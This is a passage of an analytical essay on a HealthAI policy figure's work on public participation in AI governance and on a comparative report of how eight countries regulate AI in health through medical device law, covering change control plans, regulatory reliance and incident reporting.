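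The follow-up survey has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that 44 organisations can't represent all of civil society, but still conclude that the results give "a clear mandate" for binding prohibitions, audits and crisis plans. Their "consensus score" is an average of rankings, so it doesn't show how much the organisations agreed.

The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, launched during the summit, plans to choose its participants differently. Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizens' debates, set it up with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, they aimed to bring together 10,000 people from over 100 countries in 2025 and 2026. Participants would match their country's population in age, gender and education, and would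 learn about AI and discuss it before giving their views. The coalition began with an assembly of nearly 70 students.

A smaller project, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, has already selected participants at random. In November 2025, it brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who produced 20 proposals. The project also drew on a survey of 734 residents. A proposal from this assembly is better evidence of what ordinary residents would support after thinking about the subject than a popular proposal on Make.org's site.

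Deliberation has weaknesses too. Forty people are too few to give precise percentages, and the coalition's 10,000 would come to no more than about 100 per country on average. Someone also has to choose the question, the experts and the background material. After days of learning about AI, participants no longer resemble the public they came from, so their conclusions show what people might think if they had the time, which may differ from what voters think now. Governments could reasonably use an open call to collect ideas and a representative group to weigh them.

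### Leal's part and her own views

Leal's role in the Paris consultation is not documented. Make.org credits no individual staff in its report, and The Future Society names nobody in its summary of the final report. Her employment dates don't show whether she was involved. The Future Society does say that her colleague Tereza Zoumpalova worked on its summit projects. The follow-up survey has four authors, including Zoumpalova but not Leal.

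The closest thing to a signed comment on the summit is a one-line entry in a timeline of international events in the December 2025 health landscape report. In it, Leal and colleagues list the summit's outcome as investments in the European AI industry and don't mention the consultation.

Leal has spoken about participation more generally, telling Narratives of Purpose that Brazilians believe in civil society's role "at the heart of policies and governance", and that her Brazilian background carries over into her work. She also said that HealthAI tries to practise "inclusive and participatory AI governance" through its community of practice, where people from different countries and sectors discuss shared problems.

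The landscape report is more specific about method. Leal and colleagues urge civil society, patient groups and academics to press for "co-led, structured, evidence-based participatory processes" that include the communities AI affects. They also recommend that governments build participation into policymaking. "Co-led" most naturally means that the people affected help run the process and choose its questions. The Paris consultation was structured, and a non-profit led the expert half. But members of the public answered a question the organisers had set and didn't control how the organisers grouped their answers.

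Leal seems to have organised groups in mind more than individual citizens. Her own example of participation, HealthAI's community of practice, has more than 400 members, all of them institutions. She doesn't say in these sources whether she also wants governments to consult randomly selected citizens, as the Swiss assembly did.

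## Coordinating AI rules between countries, with health as the test case

In the landscape report of December 2025, her longest signed work, Leal and colleagues compare how eight countries govern AI in health and call for shared minimum rules. Her earlier article on the 2023 Athens Roundtable dealt with AI and the law more broadly. In a 2025 interview, she argued that other sectors could learn how to govern AI from the health sector.

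### The Athens Roundtable article

OECD.AI published Leal's article "Bridging the gap in AI governance and the rule of law" on 26 October 2023, five weeks before that year's Roundtable. Its subtitle is a question about how AI will affect "political, judicial, and legislative action". The theme was hers as well as her employer's, since her OECD.AI profile describes her whole career as an effort to bridge the gap between new technologies and the rule of law.

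The 2023 Athens Roundtable took place at George Washington University on 30 November and 1 December. Five members of Congress took part, including Senator Brian Schatz, who spoke about the importance of proactive legislation, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023). The invitation, IISTP's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), listed the organisers' concerns as safety and security, the spread of generative AI, the growing power of large technology companies, and the need for countries to coordinate. The Roundtable continued after Leal left. Its seventh edition brought 140 people to London in December 2025, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026).

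The Future Society also proposed ten principles for designing AI governance institutions, and options for a secretariat to serve the network of national AI safety institutes. OECD.AI lists neither among Leal's publications.

### Too many initiatives

Governments that want to lead in AI tend to measure success by computing power, electricity supply, frontier research, data and investment. Leal and colleagues object that none of these measures AI's effect on people's health. They consider it a failure if AI advances while health does not improve. They also argue that the main obstacles to responsible AI in health lie in governance rather than technology.

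One of those problems is that many international bodies are working on similar rules at the same time. The paper's timeline lists 27 meetings, agreements and publications between June 2024 and August 2025. In that period the OECD updated its AI principles, the Council of Europe opened its treaty on AI and human rights for signature, the African Union launched a continental strategy, and a conference in Shanghai ended with a proposal for another global body.

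Medical device regulation has the same problem on a smaller scale. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), founded in 2011, brings together regulators from 10 jurisdictions and has more than 20 affiliates. The Global Harmonization Working Party, founded in 1996 with a focus on Asia, now has 32 member countries, many of them in the Global South, and admits companies as well as regulators. Some countries belong to both groups. Leal and colleagues call this arrangement a "kaleidoscope" of initiatives. In June 2025 the Working Party withdrew from the IMDRF.

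The paper proposes that governments look for "minimum common denominators", a small set of requirements that every country could accept and then add to. Companies sell the same AI product across borders, and patients can suffer if each country has its own idea of what counts as safe. The paper argues against a single world law, on the grounds that countries have a right to differ and rules should suit local conditions.

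A long list of meetings is weak evidence that overlap does harm. Many of the 27 items had different purposes. A G7 toolkit for civil servants, for example, doesn't conflict with a human rights treaty. Better evidence would be a safe product that reached patients late because two regulators made incompatible demands. The paper also finds that all eight countries are moving towards the IMDRF's way of classifying medical software, which suggests that the competing forums haven't prevented agreement on the basics. The overlap may mainly burden small health ministries, which have few officials to send to so many meetings.

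A United Nations resolution of August 2025, the last item on the timeline, created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can give governments a common account of the evidence, and the Dialogue gives them a place to discuss it. Neither can make binding rules, so any shared minimum standard for medical AI would still have to come from national regulators.

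### What the eight countries have in common

The landscape report covers Brazil, China, India, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Vietnam and Zambia. All eight combine a national AI strategy, data protection law, digital health systems and medical device law, and they regulate AI in health mainly through device law. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) introduced the concept of software as a medical device in 2013, and regulators now apply it to AI, asking for more evidence when the risk is higher.

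This gives countries a quick start, because they already have a regulator that can keep an unsafe device off the market. Leal and colleagues identify three places where it falls short:

- **Software that changes after approval.** Device law assumes a finished product. An AI system that keeps learning from new patients may become less accurate, or biased, after the regulator has checked it. Many agencies put most of their effort into approval and then rely on occasional audits and voluntary reports.
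- **Products without a clinical purpose.** Wellness apps and AI companions can affect the mental health of millions of people without counting as medical devices. Chatbots built on large language models fit the rules badly too.
- **Software that hospitals make for themselves.** Many countries exempt it or apply weaker rules, although it can make the same mistakes as a commercial product.

For the first gap, the paper favours the predetermined change control plan, a tool that regulators in the US, UK and Canada developed together. For example, the maker of software that reads chest scans could state in advance that it will retrain the software every year, which data it will use, and how accurate each new version must be. Once the regulator has approved the plan, the maker can release new versions that meet it without applying again. The three regulators' 2023 principles require such changes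 to be "focused and bounded", so a plan couldn't also allow the software to start diagnosing heart disease.

The paper identifies four challenges shared by the eight countries. Several agencies share responsibility and coordinate poorly. Rules for AI that changes after approval are inadequate. Electricity, internet access and digital skills are unevenly spread, especially between cities and the countryside. Governments announce ambitious strategies without the detailed rules or staff to enforce them.

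The third challenge doesn't fit well with the claim that the main obstacles are matters of governance, because a clinic without reliable power can't run diagnostic software however good the rules are. The second challenge is also partly technical, since the paper describes the science of measuring AI systems that change as underdeveloped. Governments can pay for power lines and research, but counting that as governance would make the term cover almost anything a government does.

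The paper's discussion of the first challenge draws on two countries outside the eight, South Korea and Peru. South Korea has both a general AI law and a law on digital medical products. The medical law takes precedence where it covers a requirement, and the general law applies to the rest. Peru also has a general AI law, but its detailed rules have no section on health, so the digital and health authorities have to settle overlaps case by case. Korea's rule is simple and would help with the EU's problem of dual supervision because it settles which law applies, though the two authorities still have to agree on what the medical law covers.

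#### How far to trust the comparison

The study is based on laws, policy documents and published research. Six of the eight countries belong to HealthAI's Global Regulatory Network, a group of national regulators that the agency trains and advises, and members of the network reviewed the chapters. These reviewers could correct factual errors, but they also had an interest in a favourable account.

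Some chapters read as generous to the countries they cover. The report presents Zambian clinics' use of solar panels and generators as proof of the country's "adaptability", but elsewhere it describes unreliable electricity as a barrier to using AI at all. The chapter on the United States, which is outside the network, is blunter. Co-written by Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, it reports that recalls came within a year of clearance twice as often as the historical average for devices cleared by the same route, and that most of the recalled devices had no documented clinical validation. The report's criticisms of network members are therefore more convincing than its praise for them.

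### Brazil and the United Kingdom

Brazil and the UK both regulate medical AI through device law, but they disagree about whether a country also needs a general AI law.

| | Brazil | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024, before the lower house in late 2025 | None, with five principles for existing regulators to apply |
| Device regulator | ANVISA | MHRA |
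| Rules for AI in devices | Same as for other medical software, with an AI update planned | Under reform, with a scheme for testing AI devices |
| AI that keeps learning | None authorised by late 2025 | Change plans agreed in advance, based on the joint principles |

Like the EU AI Act, Brazil's bill would put extra duties on high-risk AI systems. It treats health as high-risk, but Leal and colleagues point out that it has no chapter on health and doesn't explain how its duties would fit with ANVISA's device rules. If Brazil passed the bill unchanged, it could have the same overlap between AI rules and device rules that the EU is now trying to remove.

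The UK asks its existing regulators to apply principles such as safety, fairness and accountability in their own fields. In 2024 the government announced plans for a law on the most powerful AI models, but later delayed the bill until at least summer 2026. In health, the MHRA runs the AI Airlock, where companies test AI devices under supervision. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a commission of outside experts to recommend new rules.

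The difference would matter to a company whose chest-scan software keeps learning. In Brazil, ANVISA would treat the product as an innovative technology and examine it more closely. The company would have to show that it stays safe and effective in use, and might need a new review whenever an update changed what it does for patients. The UK is moving towards letting the company agree on changes with the regulator beforehand. This is faster, but its safety depends on whether the regulator can foresee what might go wrong. Brazil's approach depends less on foresight, but may delay updates that would help patients.

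Brazil also exempts some low- or moderate-risk software that hospitals develop for their own use and don't sell. One of the report's three gaps is therefore a deliberate part of a framework that the report describes as "robust".

The countries also differ in infrastructure. The UK is connecting hospital data through a national platform. Brazil has a comparable national network for health records, and the share of rural households with internet access has risen from 33% in 2016 to 74%, compared with 85% in cities. Leal and colleagues want countries to learn from one another but warn against copying laws without first studying these differences. An AI product that needs a constant connection may work well in São Paulo but poorly in the Amazon, even if regulators in both the UK and Brazil have approved it.

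### Reliance, early warning and smaller groups

The recommendations address five audiences, and the ones for civil society are mostly about participation in policymaking. The other four sets are as follows:

| Audience | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Governments | Create a formal body to coordinate agencies; invest in electricity, internet access and AI literacy |
| Device regulators | Write guidance on AI within device law, covering products after sale; rely on one another's reviews; use test schemes such as the AI Airlock |
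| International bodies | Agree on baseline standards; talk to countries beyond the like-minded; coordinate on risks that cross borders |
| Developers and hospitals | Document systems, audit them for bias and define human oversight; report incidents internally and to shared warning systems |

Regulatory reliance means one regulator uses another's assessment to help make its own decision. It could help a country like Zambia, where seven hospitals have used software from the Indian company Qure.ai to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. A small agency could start from a larger agency's assessment and spend its own time checking whether the software works with local patients and equipment.

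Reliance also spreads one regulator's mistakes to others. In October 2025 British and American regulators announced plans for the UK to accept devices that the US has cleared, including through the 510(k) route. Under this route a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. The recall figures in the report's US chapter are a reason for the UK to be careful, since it would also accept devices that the US had cleared after a weak review.

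Sharing early warnings between countries would reduce that danger. If a Brazilian hospital noticed that the chest-scan software missed tumours on a new type of scanner, regulators in other countries could hear about it before it happened there. Countries would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and hospitals and companies would need a reason to report failures that might expose them to lawsuits. Leal and colleagues recognise that voluntary reporting is often not enough and call for mandatory reports on how AI devices perform in use. This is among their most useful proposals because the reports would reveal problems that no regulator had thought to test for.

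The authors have an institutional interest in these proposals, because HealthAI is building its own early-warning system and a public directory of registered AI products, and its network exists to help regulators cooperate. The proposals may still be right, but the report isn't independent support for HealthAI's programme. HealthAI launched a test version of the directory, covering selected countries in the network, at its London forum in November 2026. Regulators from Brazil, Portugal, Singapore and Zambia were due to discuss reliance for AI devices there. The forum's programme doesn't list a launch of the warning system.

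The report also suggests that smaller groups of countries may move faster than the large forums. This is compatible with its complaint about too many initiatives, to which HealthAI's own network adds one more, if the small groups take on narrow tasks. For example, three regulators agreed on the principles for change plans, and both the US and Canada have since put the idea into their own guidance. A small group that writes one usable rule does more for a common minimum than another general declaration. However, small groups tend to consist of rich countries, and Zambia would gain little from a standard designed for clinics that all have a data scientist. The report also calls for dialogue beyond like-minded countries.

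### The argument of the Paris interview

Leal gave her most personal account of why health matters at a digital health conference in Paris. The episode's listing, Narratives of Purpose's *On Bridging Theory and Practice in Health AI*, confirms that this was the 2025 conference. Her argument, put in order, runs like this:

1. AI governance "all comes down to accountability", and accountability applies in any setting.
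2. Health is "the most consequential domain for society" in AI governance.
3. Health already has strict regulation and long experience of making products safer.
4. So people who solve the problems of governing AI in health can take that knowledge to other sectors.

She was speaking informally and didn't define accountability, but the landscape report suggests what she may have in mind. It calls for developers to document their systems, check them for bias, make clear who oversees them and report what goes wrong. If a system harms someone, an investigator can then find out what happened and who should answer for it. Accountability in this sense applies widely, but governments also have to decide which uses to allow, because a company could be fully accountable for a system that nobody should have built.

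The second premise is stronger than her argument requires. Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons could reasonably say that health is not the most consequential domain. The strictest requirements in the EU's Code of Practice apply to risks like cyberattacks and weapons. To be a good place to learn, health only has to be important enough that failures matter and governments pay attention, and it clearly is.

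The third premise both supports her case and limits it. Health is a good place to develop rules because it has specialist regulators, clinical trials, licensed doctors and established ways of recording harm, which most other sectors lack. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications usually needs no regulator's approval before sale, so nobody would be there to approve the kind of change plan that works for chest-scan software. A government would have to create such a regulator before it could adopt the rule.

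The final step is hardest for general-purpose models. Device regulation starts from an intended use that a regulator can check, but a general model has no fixed use, so no single trial could show whether it works. Change plans have a similar problem, because a new version may behave differently in thousands of tasks at once, and such a change is not "focused and bounded".

In their report, Leal and her colleagues find that device law doesn't handle large language models well, leaves out wellness apps and lacks good ways to monitor systems that keep changing. Health therefore doesn't yet have answers for some of the systems where other sectors most need them. Leal signed the report about six months after the interview, and it doesn't repeat her claim about transfer. She and her colleagues instead see general AI laws as a needed addition to device law, provided the two don't duplicate or contradict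 each other.

A more modest version of her claim still holds. She told Narratives of Purpose that people could transfer "knowledge", which needn't mean whole laws. Medicine has long dealt with products that people use for purposes the maker never tested. Doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved conditions, and regulators collect reports of side effects whatever the reason for the prescription. Incident reporting for AI could work the same way, because harm would prompt a report whatever the system's intended use. The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

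Drug safety systems depend on doctors and pharmacists who can recognise a side effect and know where to report it. A person who becomes more isolated while talking to an AI companion may have no professional involved. The company holds the conversation records, and in many countries no health regulator has the authority to ask for them.
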